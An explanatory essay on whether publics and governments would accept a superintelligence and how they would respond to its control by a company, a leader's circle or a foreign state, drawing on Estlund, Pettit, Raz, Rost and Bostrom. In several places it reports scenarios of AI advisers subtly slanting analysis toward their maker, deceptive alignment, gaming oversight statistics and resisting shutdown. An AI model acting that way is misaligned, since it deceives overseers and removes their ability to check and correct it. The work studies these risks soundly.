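# Political Toleration of Superintelligence and Government Responses to Its Control by a Few

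## What the question asks

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, including strategy, science and persuasion. None exists yet, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that leaders of major AI laboratories project one within years. Philosophers, lawyers, company executives and AI forecasters have begun to debate two linked political questions. Would publics and governments accept a system that understands the world far better than they do? And what would governments do if only one company, a few companies or a small circle of officials controlled it?

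Writers define superintelligence slightly differently. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) mean general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities and can bring revolutionary advances across a very wide range of sectors. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal paper, requires superiority in almost all meaningful fields of activity and raises the question of whether human law would stay sovereign alongside such an AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sets a lower bar in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His "powerful AI" is a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It works alone for days or weeks at a time, and its owner can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One copy would barely count as a superintelligence, if at all; the political problem comes from millions of copies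 working together.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei imagines that a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world around 2027, each of them far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. The country takes ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. He asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser who has to report on it, and suggests that a competent report would call it perhaps the most serious security threat in a century.

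*Extreme power concentration*, by Hadshar, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, illustrates what judging such a system would be like with an invented scenario. A US president in the early 2030s proposes to block a merger that would give one company control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models from the government's AI council predict that blocking it would lead to collapse and to China overtaking the United States. Citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger and get a persuasive case for it, because most of those advisers are weaker products of the two merging companies. The president drops the proposal. The council's systems have tilted the analysis in favour of their maker, but the traces are too subtle for less advanced models to detect.

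To the president, honest advice would have looked almost the same. Governments already rely on people who know more than they do, such as central bankers and constitutional judges, and Rost treats this as a milder form of the problem. The arrangement works because a legislature can watch the experts, assess their results and take the job back. But a far superior system could understand its overseers much better than they understood it. In that case, a ministry couldn't check its forecasts, a court couldn't follow its reasoning, and voters couldn't tell whether its results were as good as they looked.

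### Three senses of toleration

Political toleration here means that the public accepts a system enough not to force its removal and that governments let it operate. It doesn't require anyone to think the system has a right to its influence, though many people would expect the term to include this. There are therefore three separate conditions: people accept the system, people regard its influence as rightful, and governments refrain from stopping or seizing it.

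Legitimacy is the right to rule or decide for others, as distinct from the power to do so or the skill to do it well. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri asks whether people believe that those who hold power exercise it rightfully. Surveys can measure only that belief, and a population can be mistaken about who has the right to rule it.

Abiri uses social media as an example of acceptance without legitimacy. The platforms widened access, made it easier to speak and organize, and drew enormous audiences, but people still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Meta, the owner of Facebook, responded by creating an Oversight Board that issues reasoned opinions much as a court does. In Abiri's view, such bodies can justify how a company moderates content, but they leave open why the company should hold that power at all.

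The reverse also happens. In elections, voters routinely remove governments whose right to rule they accept. They could do the same to an AI system that a parliament had properly authorized.

Governments can hold back when much of the public would like them to act. By June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described "a remarkable public backlash against unregulated approaches to AI". On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions, according to Görgen's *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026). A government could also seize a system that its citizens like. In Hadshar's scenario, the US government places all US AI development under a classified council because it fears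 China, and the product's popularity does not affect the decision.

Acceptance also becomes harder to interpret as AI systems grow more persuasive. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "super-persuader", a system that can talk almost any person or group into almost any position or deal. They argue that if one existed, consent could no longer make a transaction unobjectionable as it does now. They suggest that consent might count only when the person had a qualified AI adviser, or when an "AI guardian" had approved the deal. The same doubt would apply to a public that came to accept a superintelligence after talking to it for a year.

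The usual reason for thinking that a superintelligence would automatically be legitimate is its superior skill. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) distinguishes detecting errors from having the authority to choose which errors a society acts on, though it acknowledges the temptation to defer to an AI that would see more than people, judge more consistently and have no personal stake. Training also shapes what a system notices. Bostrom and colleagues are less sure that the old norms would survive. If a superintelligence could already work out everything that voters know and want, participation would lose its practical uses. It might keep only whatever value it has in itself, and might even come to look "quaint and perverse".

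### Who controls the system

Much of the argument about governments concerns power concentration, in which a very small group gains control over a country or the world without effective checks. How governments are likely to react depends on who is in that group.

Suppose that one company is far ahead of the other frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time. Amodei ranks AI companies as a danger below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that lead in AI, and undemocratic states with large datacentres. He finds it "somewhat awkward" to include his own industry, but it has the models, the computing power, the expertise and the users. He writes that it mainly lacks the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. The company's home government has the widest choice of responses here. It could regulate the company, buy from it, or nationalize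 it, taking ownership and full control. It could also pursue soft nationalization, increasing its control step by step while the company stays privately owned.

When a few companies are at about the same level, the state can turn to a competitor if one refuses its terms. This is roughly the present situation. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years.

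A head of government with a loyal circle is a stranger case, because the controller is part of the government whose reaction is in question. The question is then how courts, legislators, soldiers and other officials respond. The fear here is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI in place of the many people a coup once needed. Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that the leaders of large undertakings have always had to persuade such a workforce that the work was at least acceptable. A leader would not have to persuade military AI whose makers had trained it to obey the leader rather than the law.

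Finally, a foreign state may hold the system, out of reach of domestic law. One peaceful tool is export controls, which legally limit giving a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. US controls on advanced chips for China are the main example. For most countries, a system held by an American company is also foreign.

These cases can turn into one another. The council in Hadshar's scenario starts as a government body with nine seats, three of them held by the leading company. Within a few years, company executives are strong enough to take it over.

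### How a lead could become decisive

Developers choose who may use a model. The most open option is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Under restricted access, only the developer and parties that it or a government chooses can use the model, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organization, whether or not it later releases the model. Internal deployment matters most for governments because officials and voters may be reacting to products that are weaker than the models the developer uses internally.

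Internal use would also drive an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do AI research and each improvement makes them better at it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why the effect could be large. Total research effort, nearly all of it human at present, grows by less than 5% a year. Meanwhile, the computing power used in notable AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplied together, these give more than tenfold annual growth in effective training compute. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training add perhaps another factor of three.

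MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in under a decade once AI labour rivals human labour in research. Political institutions would not speed up to match. To illustrate this, they imagine the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times faster, so that it lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev.

The same process could turn a few companies into one. Cotra's point is that a fixed gap in calendar time becomes a much bigger gap in capability when progress speeds up. Some rough arithmetic helps. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a three-month lead is worth a factor of 1.8. If it grows tenfold a month, the same three months are worth a factor of 1,000. (Capability does not rise in proportion to compute, so this gives only the shape of the problem.)

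The most extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all opposition. Bostrom and colleagues think that in some scenarios the first to gain this advantage could determine the whole future. A lead that large is far from certain. Hadshar allows that an intelligence explosion might never start, or might peter out soon enough for others to catch up, and that commercial competition might keep strong models in many hands.

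### Where AI stands in December 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers produced by a model that the public cannot use, the clearest recent sign of AI's strength. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and listed results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results.

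Mathematicians now have more proofs than they have had time to absorb. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that people could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in these papers, if and when they understood them. The alternative he sees is to leave the understanding to AI as well. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so people can know that those theorems are true without following the arguments. A cabinet would be in a worse position than mathematicians, because no such checker exists for a budget or a peace treaty.

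None of this amounts to superintelligence in the full sense, which would require a comparable lead in strategy, persuasion and nearly everything else. AI development also still needs people. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models but is "not there yet" on a system that can design and build its successor alone.

### The main positions

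People who make the same forecast can want opposite things. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, demands state ownership because he does not want such a dangerous technology in the hands of oligarchs. Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalization is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and is worried by that prospect. Adam Thierer argues against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but a reader could agree with him completely and still expect it to happen. Amodei's call for private development, with mandatory outside tests and government power to block dangerous models, is also a proposal, not a forecast. Rost's doubts about whether a superintelligence could govern rightfully support a prediction only if people would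 act on such doubts.

Taken purely as forecasts, the main positions are:

| Position | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Refusal on principle | Publics and legislatures would deny the system binding authority, however good its advice. |
| Reliance and acceptance | People would come to depend on it so heavily that few would want it removed. |
| State control | The home government would take over the system or its developer, at a stroke or by degrees. |
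| Private hands under public rules | Companies would keep it, while governments tested models and blocked dangerous ones. |
| Overpowering the state | Its controllers would grow too strong for any government to overrule. |
| Action by rival states | Other states would try to stop, slow or match it before its holder pulled out of reach. |

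## The view that people could not rightly be governed by a far superior mind

People who forecast that publics and legislatures would refuse a superintelligence binding authority usually start from a moral claim. They think that the system would have no right to that authority, however good its decisions were. Most of the argument comes from political philosophers who were writing about people, and in particular about whether the wise or the well educated should rule everyone else. Carried over to AI, it runs roughly like this:

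1. Some political decisions are better than others, and a superintelligence would know better than people which ones those are.
2. Knowing better does not by itself give anyone a right to rule.
3. A right to rule needs a justification that every reasonable outlook could accept, and people could reasonably doubt any justification offered for a system they cannot check.
4. A ruler that nobody can check is a master, even if it is kind.
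5. So a superintelligence could not rightly govern people.
6. People and their governments would therefore not let it govern.

Only the last line is a forecast, and it needs support of its own.

### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund supplies the second and third steps. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. He breaks the case for it into three claims: there are true standards for judging political decisions, a few people know those standards better than the rest, and their knowledge entitles them to authority. Estlund grants the first two, which many democrats attack. He argues that if no political outcome were better than another, activists who fight for civil rights because they think the law unjust would be deeply confused. And if fairness were all that mattered in a procedure, a coin flip would do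 as well as an election and cost much less.

Estlund rejects only the step from knowledge to authority, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than a patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he considers the principle needed to justify that step, that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under this principle, people could determine whether Catholics had a right to rule just by settling whether Catholicism was correct.

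Estlund argues that expertise is not enough to give someone legitimate power over other people, because those people may reasonably deny the expertise. The power needs a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. Estlund disqualifies crazy and vicious views, so a racist's objection to equal citizenship does not count. But he treats many false views as qualified. Even if the pope knew God's will, an atheist could validly object to laws based on Catholic doctrine. Estlund leaves most of the boundary between qualified and disqualified views undefined, although a good deal depends on where it lies.

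Estlund conjectures that no group's claim to superior political wisdom would pass this test. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, he applies it to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He accepts that education helps people rule well, but the educated might share some flaw that cancels the benefit. Even if a government corrected the favoured group for race, class, sex and religion, a doubter could still suspect a bias that nobody knows how to measure. Given the history of privileged rulers, Estlund does not think that suspicion is crazy, so it counts against the proposal.

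The same doubt looks stronger when the expert is a machine. Rost cites research on "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves as intended during evaluation but pursues other goals in use. He adds that current methods for looking inside models identify individual features but don't explain decisions. On Estlund's test, it is enough that a reasonable person could suspect the system of having a hidden flaw, without anyone having to show that it has one.

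Aristotle, whom Estlund discusses, poses a problem for this view. He thought that a group usually decides better than its wisest member, but he made an exception for someone so far above the rest that consulting them would gain nothing and lose much. He thought such a person ought to rule, and that it would be "ridiculous" for the others to claim authority over him. A superintelligence might fit that description. Estlund's objection survives, since it never relied on the group being wiser. But it does rely on the fact that no human is so obviously better that every qualified person would agree. After twenty years of visibly better decisions from a machine, it might become unreasonable to deny that it knew how to stop an epidemic, though its judgement about whose lives to put at risk first would stay open to dispute for much longer.

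The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Estlund was answering, replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund's book takes up a similar worry. He says majority rule needs justifying too, because it puts the losers of each vote under the winners, but unequal suffrage carries an extra burden of proof because it places some people under others formally and permanently. Government by a superintelligence would place all of humanity under it in the same way.

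Other philosophers reach Estlund's conclusion for different reasons. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the acceptability test does not rule out every argument for expert rule, and he offers a more modest objection to it. The available options can depend on who is choosing, so ordinary people's mediocre choice from a good set may be better than experts' best choice from a bad one. For example, people might pay a tax they had voted for but evade the same tax if a machine imposed it. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff argues that an expert's orders are worth following only if following them is easier than working the matter out oneself. He also argues that in a divided society, people who have reason to obey experts will have reason to obey different ones. Viehoff's first point would be much weaker against a superintelligence, because its orders could be simple even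 where its reasons were not. His second would hold for as long as people trusted different systems.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even when the jury got it wrong, because trials tend to find the truth and all qualified points of view can agree that they do. Democracy, likewise, has to be more accurate than chance and the most accurate method that is generally acceptable. Estlund concedes that more accurate methods may exist. The loss from forgoing them may be tolerable if the alternative is rule by human experts, but it could be very large if the alternative is rule by a superintelligence.

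His theory may even allow such a system to govern. He holds that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, the authority binds people as though they had consented. Refusing a system that could end most disease might well be wrong. But the case for it would still have to rest on benefits recognizable from all qualified points of view, so it would again matter what people can check.

### A kind master

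Philip Pettit's objection would stand even if everyone agreed that the system was wise and good. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, describes freedom as not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other". He imagines a person who can walk through any of several open doors, but only because a doorkeeper who could shut them at will chooses not to. Prospect's *Just Freedom* gives his example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband denies her nothing but who is still subject to his will.

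In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent dominates a person's choice when it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do so. "At will" means that the power is unchecked, whatever the agent's motives. A superintelligence that nobody could stop from interfering would therefore dominate people's choices even if its values were good. And because misrepresentation counts as interference, a system that could mislead people undetected would have power over their choices even if it never lied.

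Pettit thinks people have enough protection, even if it is incomplete, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He allows that social norms and the prospect of being shunned may provide some of that protection. It is hard to know whether those pressures would restrain a machine.

The paper answers Niko Kolodny's rival view that the main wrong is standing below another person in a hierarchy. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that only natural persons can stand in that relation, and that ranking an individual beneath a collective body would be "a kind of category mistake". By extension, people could not be inferior to a machine in this sense, though they could be inferior to the people who controlled it. Kolodny accepts that subjection to an "alien power" may also be objectionable, but thinks this is less clear. When one company runs the system,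 both the company's power and the machine's can be objectionable by Pettit's standard, while Kolodny's main complaint would be against the company's leaders.

### Rost's six conditions

Tony Rost, who directs an organization that studies the governance of advanced AI, published a framework in April 2026 that turns these ideas into six conditions. He treats each as necessary, though he admits that no real unelected body meets all of them perfectly. He applies each condition to an existing institution, then applies all six to a superintelligence with limited powers.

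| Condition | Existing test case | Limited superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy: a defensible theory supports its right to decide | Wisconsin's top court let judges use COMPAS, a secret formula for predicting reoffending, with warnings about its limits | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability: it explains itself and faces penalties | Central banks publish minutes, testify to legislators and can lose their leaders | Depends on technical progress |
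| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators held emergency power for six months at most | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination: people can contest and override it | The European Commission answers to courts, parliament and member states, with too little political contest for some critics | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: it handles only what lower levels cannot | National parliaments can make the Commission review a proposal but not drop it | Fails; better design might help |
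| Resilience: its failure stays contained | Governments added layers of financial regulation after 2008 but gave the Financial Stability Board no enforcement power | Fails; better design might help |

The hypothetical system has far less power than a world ruler would. Its constitution confines it to a specified task, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. National and local bodies keep all other powers, people can suspend or dissolve the system, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the system honestly tries to do its job, so none of the four failures depends on malice.

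Rost thinks institutional design could repair two of these failures. The subsidiarity failure comes from a mandate that keeps growing. Legislatures notice that the system performs well and give it more work. In a crisis it oversteps its powers, succeeds, and gets approval afterwards. Its mandate also grows because complex problems rarely stay inside one jurisdiction. Rost's remedy is a set of boundaries that independent reviewers can enforce. The resilience failure arises because everything depends on one system. Several systems that checked one another might fix that, though somebody would still have to be able to tell whether they were checking one another or only agreeing.

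The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to fix. Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. COMPAS was opaque because its developer claimed a trade secret, but anyone with access could have understood the formula. A superintelligence might reason in ways that no human could follow even with full access, in which case citizens could not judge the reasons offered to them. Rost expects this to be the normal case, because a system limited to reasoning that people could follow would lose its advantage. The usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution, but here the power comes from the gap in ability, which no reform would close.

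Rost's expectation about reasoning seems too strong as a general rule. Good answers are often much easier to check than to find. Mathematicians, for example, can trust a computer-checked proof without understanding it, and a vaccine could be extremely hard to design but still be tested in an ordinary trial. Rost grants that better tools might solve the problem if it turned out to be opacity. The argument is therefore weak where results appear quickly, but strong for something like a fifty-year economic plan.

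He also responds to the complaint that anything defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail democratic tests. He replies that the framework isn't rigged, because the six conditions distinguish better existing institutions from worse ones. This answers only part of the complaint, since humans can understand all of those institutions. If a condition requires citizens to follow the reasoning behind decisions, a system whose reasoning nobody can follow will fail it almost by definition.

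### How people check a central bank

Few legislators could run monetary policy, but they don't need to in order to oversee a central bank. With help from staff economists, they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor, change the bank's mandate or appoint someone else. Even if the published minutes reveal little, legislators can still use hearings and appointments. Similarly, a judge's 200-page opinion may be difficult, but a diligent reader can understand it because judge and reader have the same kind of mind.

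Rost argues that with a superintelligence these checks would fail together, because they all depend on overseers being able to judge its performance. Legislators could see that the economy had grown but might need the system's own analysis to learn why. The system could also predict which statistics they would use to assess it and influence those statistics. There would be no governor to replace, so dismissal would have no close equivalent. Rost doubts that even a good track record, which Joseph Raz's theory of authority would let people rely on, could settle whether the system could rightly govern, because overseers would have the same difficulty judging it.

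The remaining question is whether people could switch such a ruler off. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator, and he dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. But other Romans expected him to resign and could have punished him if he had refused. To rely on a superintelligence to give up power, people would need either a system disposed to accept correction or restraints that no intelligence could get around. Researchers have not demonstrated either for a superintelligence. Rost leaves open the possibility that a system might reason its own way to accepting limits because human trust was worth having.

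### When advice becomes rule

A natural reply is that the system could advise elected people instead of ruling. Wisconsin's court applied this approach to COMPAS, which may inform a sentence but not determine it. Estlund's theory also allows it, since citizens may form their opinions about justice from whatever sources they think best. He defines authority as the moral power to create duties by giving commands. An adviser gives no commands, so it has no authority in this sense, no matter how many people follow its advice.

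Pettit's definition gives a different result, because an adviser that can misrepresent the options without anyone noticing has the power to interfere at will. The person who signs the decision chooses freely only as long as the adviser stays honest. If the adviser is a tool with no will of its own, the power belongs to whoever can adjust it. Rost makes the related point that judges can treat a score as advice because they can form a view without it. He leaves open whether that would still be possible with a far superior adviser.

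A workable test of whether officials still make the decisions is to ask what would happen if an AI system's advice were bad. Suppose a system recommends a pension reform to a finance minister. She is still deciding if her officials could find a mistake, a rival system with different owners would point it out, or the harm would show up in time to reverse course. But if she would have signed any reform the system proposed, and nobody would have known the difference for thirty years, the system has made the decision. With the same adviser, officials could still be making the decisions about traffic lights but not about pensions.

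A minister's freedom to refuse matters as well. She may be legally free to ignore the system but have no other plan and face voters who will blame her for whatever goes wrong. Her right to decide then means little in practice, even though no law has changed.

### Which standards should themselves change

Estlund, Pettit and Rost judge a would-be ruler by standards that philosophers developed for human governments. Bostrom and colleagues ask which priorities should shift if superintelligence arrives, without picking an ideology. For example, they ask whether the new circumstances give people reason to put more weight on economic equality than they do now, or to think about it differently. They arrive at twelve criteria under four headings.

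Under efficiency, they want steady progress toward safe superintelligence, serious investment in safety techniques, and an orderly transition. They also want a way to stabilize the world if a failure of global coordination would otherwise be catastrophic. This could require intensive global surveillance or a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, either of which would be very far from Pettit's ideal.

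The allocation criteria start from the fact that everyone would share the risk. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who had never heard of AI would be exposed to that risk, so fairness requires that she also get some of the benefit. Great wealth would make generosity cheap. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. Bostrom and colleagues also want enough continuity to keep wealth and power from suddenly concentrating or changing hands. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives.

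Under the population criteria, policy should prevent the mistreatment of any digital minds that can suffer and coordinate decisions about creating new ones. A digital citizen with a vote could copy itself until the copies outnumbered the human electorate. Democracies would have to deny some persons an equal vote, limit the creation of new persons, or let voting power go to whoever could pay for copies.

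The last group covers the process of government, which should bring unusual wisdom and technical understanding to the transition and adapt old norms that no longer fit. It should also be able to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements much faster than states now negotiate treaties. That speed is hard to reconcile with Rost's conditions, because overseers need time to find out what they are approving. As an alternative, Bostrom and colleagues suggest slowing AI development enough for ordinary deliberation to keep up, which fits those conditions better.

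### From "no right to rule" to "not tolerated"

Even if the moral argument succeeds, we can predict very little from it alone. Estlund says early in his book that a state without authority or legitimacy might still have enormous power. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without a free election.

Another reason for doubt, from Pettit, is that people can live under domination without noticing or resenting it, and may learn only afterwards that someone had power over them. A system that managed people gently might therefore provoke no resistance. Kolodny's idea of subordination is probably a better guide to public anger, since subordination in his sense exists only where people are aware of it. If so, people would be angrier at the system's owners than at the machine.

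Whether a government has the right to rule can affect whether it stays in power. Aristotle, quoted by Estlund, warned that shutting people out of government gives it "many enemies". But enemies matter only if they can act, and Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security and surveillance could let a regime last without support from the public or wider elites. In a working democracy, people have better ways to act on the objection. A judge can strike down a decision that the law gave a machine no power to make, and a legislature can ban such decisions in advance. The House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026, and some researchers argue that building one without humanity's explicit consent would wrongly impose on everyone.

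In the COMPAS case, the court took such objections seriously and added warnings but left the tool in use, which suggests how these objections usually end. Rost's account of growing mandates similarly describes legislatures that see good results and properly vote to hand over more authority, one field at a time. A democracy that accepted the whole moral argument might therefore forbid a superintelligence to issue orders and still follow nearly all of its advice.

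## The view that people would come to rely on it and accept it

Some philosophical arguments imply that people could have good reason to follow a superintelligence's advice, or even its orders. Some AI researchers expect people to go along with it whether or not they have good reason, because they would gradually lose the ability to manage without it.

### Obeying because it helps

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that an authority earns the right to command by serving reasons people already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its three conditions:

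1. Normal justification: a person acts better on the reasons she already has if she lets the authority guide her than if she doesn't.
2. Independence: on the matter in question, acting on those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.
3. Dependence: the authority bases its commands on its own attempt to weigh those same reasons.

Farmers who share a river during a drought each have reason to leave enough water for the others, but they may not be able to work out how much that is. If an AI system sets quotas that keep everyone's crops alive, a farmer who follows her quota does what she already had reason to do. In Raz's theory, the quota replaces her own weighing of the matter rather than adding one more consideration to it, so she should keep to it even if she thinks it is slightly off.

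These conditions do not require the authority to be human or elected. Consent has only a marginal role. As Kirby explains, it can legitimize a regime that would otherwise fall just short. Raz therefore offers a fairly direct way to argue that a machine could rule rightfully. Some philosophers think he sets the wrong test for governments, and *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that normal justification does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

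Even on Raz's own terms, a superintelligence's authority would have limits. He thinks people partly create their own lives through their choices, so a system that could pick someone's career better than she could might still have no authority to do it. It is less clear whether a country's choices deserve similar protection, because the independence condition is about an individual's autonomy. The dependence condition also restricts the system's owners. If the system weighed its maker's profits alongside the farmers' needs, it would fail the condition even if its quotas were better than any the farmers could devise.

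Raz also writes that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby takes this to mean that people must believe the authority meets the other conditions, and that reasonable inquiry would confirm it. But he finds passages in Raz that suggest otherwise, and argues that Raz must either keep this condition or drop it. If he keeps it, people who obey still rely on their own judgement to decide whom to obey. If he drops it, a government could rightfully act on true beliefs about the good life that its citizens reject.

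Without the extra condition, a superintelligence could have authority over people who could not tell it from a fraud. The condition would limit its authority to matters where people could check its results, which probably include the farmers' quotas but not a fifty-year economic plan.

### Rule by the knowledgeable

The political philosopher Jason Brennan starts from the harm that bad decisions do. In *Against Democracy*, in The National Interest, he imagines a murder trial in which a third of the jurors flip a coin, a third dislike the defendant's skin colour and a third believe a conspiracy theory. He says anyone would demand a retrial. Elections also impose wars, taxes and laws on people who can't opt out, and Brennan thinks voters are too ignorant and biased to be trusted with these decisions. The principle behind this argument, which Munn quotes, is roughly that it is presumably unjust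 to take people's life, liberty or property through incompetent decisions. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan responds to Estlund's acceptability objection by arguing that even if it shows that restricted voting is unjust, universal suffrage is more unjust.

Brennan writes that "governments are like hammers, not poems," and that people should use whichever one works best. But his principle only rules out incompetent decision-makers. It doesn't entitle the most competent one to rule, so although a superintelligence would seem to govern very well, an electorate that knew enough would also satisfy the principle.

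Brennan also insists that any reasonable epistocracy would spread power widely and keep checks and balances. He says no modern supporter of the idea wants philosopher-kings, and a single superintelligence in charge would be one. His own proposals include exams for voters, extra votes for the informed, an expert board that could veto laws, and combining votes with quiz results to estimate what the public would want if it were informed.

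The blogger Scott Alexander has imagined an AI version of that last proposal. Parekh (2026) describes it in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Decides?* as a "Parliament of Angels" in which everyone has an AI representative that votes as they would after studying each issue for thousands of hours. This would spread power as Brennan wants, provided the representatives are independent of one another and of whoever built them.

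Whether people would accept a superintelligence depends on whether they trust it. Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, objects that Brennan mistakes competence for trustworthiness. A superintelligence could get full marks on any exam Brennan might set, but we would learn nothing about its aims from the result. A critic at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, agrees with much of Brennan's criticism of voters but suspects that we lack the knowledge to make epistocracy work well. A superintelligence might supply that knowledge.

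### How reliance would build up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed account of how people might come to accept AI rule, though that account has little to do with whether they should. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever seized power. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

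Labour's share of US output has stayed around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing work that companies need. Once AI does that work better and more cheaply, income no longer flows mainly to workers. Companies also start letting AI make decisions about investment, suppliers and hiring, because it decides faster.

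Suppose one insurer has staff review every claim, while a competitor lets an AI system settle claims within minutes and charges 20% less. Customers move to the competitor. None of them has decided that machines should judge insurance claims, but the insurer that kept human reviewers goes out of business.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to come to rely on AI throughout the economy, and give several reasons this would be hard to resist. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power. Employers owe their human workers a minimum wage and social security contributions but owe almost nothing comparable for AI. People also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which can begin before the machines are ready and leaves fewer people who could take the work back.

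A similar process happens in culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such beliefs going without human followers. People would welcome these systems because they offer patience and affection that other people often can't. Eventually, people could need them to take part in much of public life, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

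Governments adopt AI because it costs less than officials and because rival states are adopting it. Some rulers would also welcome officials that don't form factions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states expanded education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. If AI provides the tax revenue and staffs the security forces, a government loses much less by ignoring its citizens.

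Elections would continue, but the winners would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was, so electing different people might change little. Protest would also weaken. A general strike threatens a government that needs the strikers' labor, and police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. With automated industry, the government would no longer need the strikers, and with automated policing, it would no longer depend on officers who might refuse. Better surveillance would also let it break up protests before they start.

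Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, as a partial precedent. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But the precedent doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government loses one reason to depend on its citizens, although Norway's government still needs Norwegian workers and soldiers.

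Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would give citizens money again, but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them and could threaten to stop paying.

They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment would be obvious to everyone. In a simplified model they present, wages rise as automation begins and collapse before it is complete. If that is right, people would be most able to object while they were still getting richer, and would have lost much of that power by the time they had the best reason to use it.

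### Consent and dependence

Consent and dependence can look the same from outside, because in both cases nobody switches the system off. People consent to a system when they have a fair idea of what they are accepting and could realistically refuse it, both at the start and later. They depend on it when giving it up would now do them too much harm, whatever they think of it.

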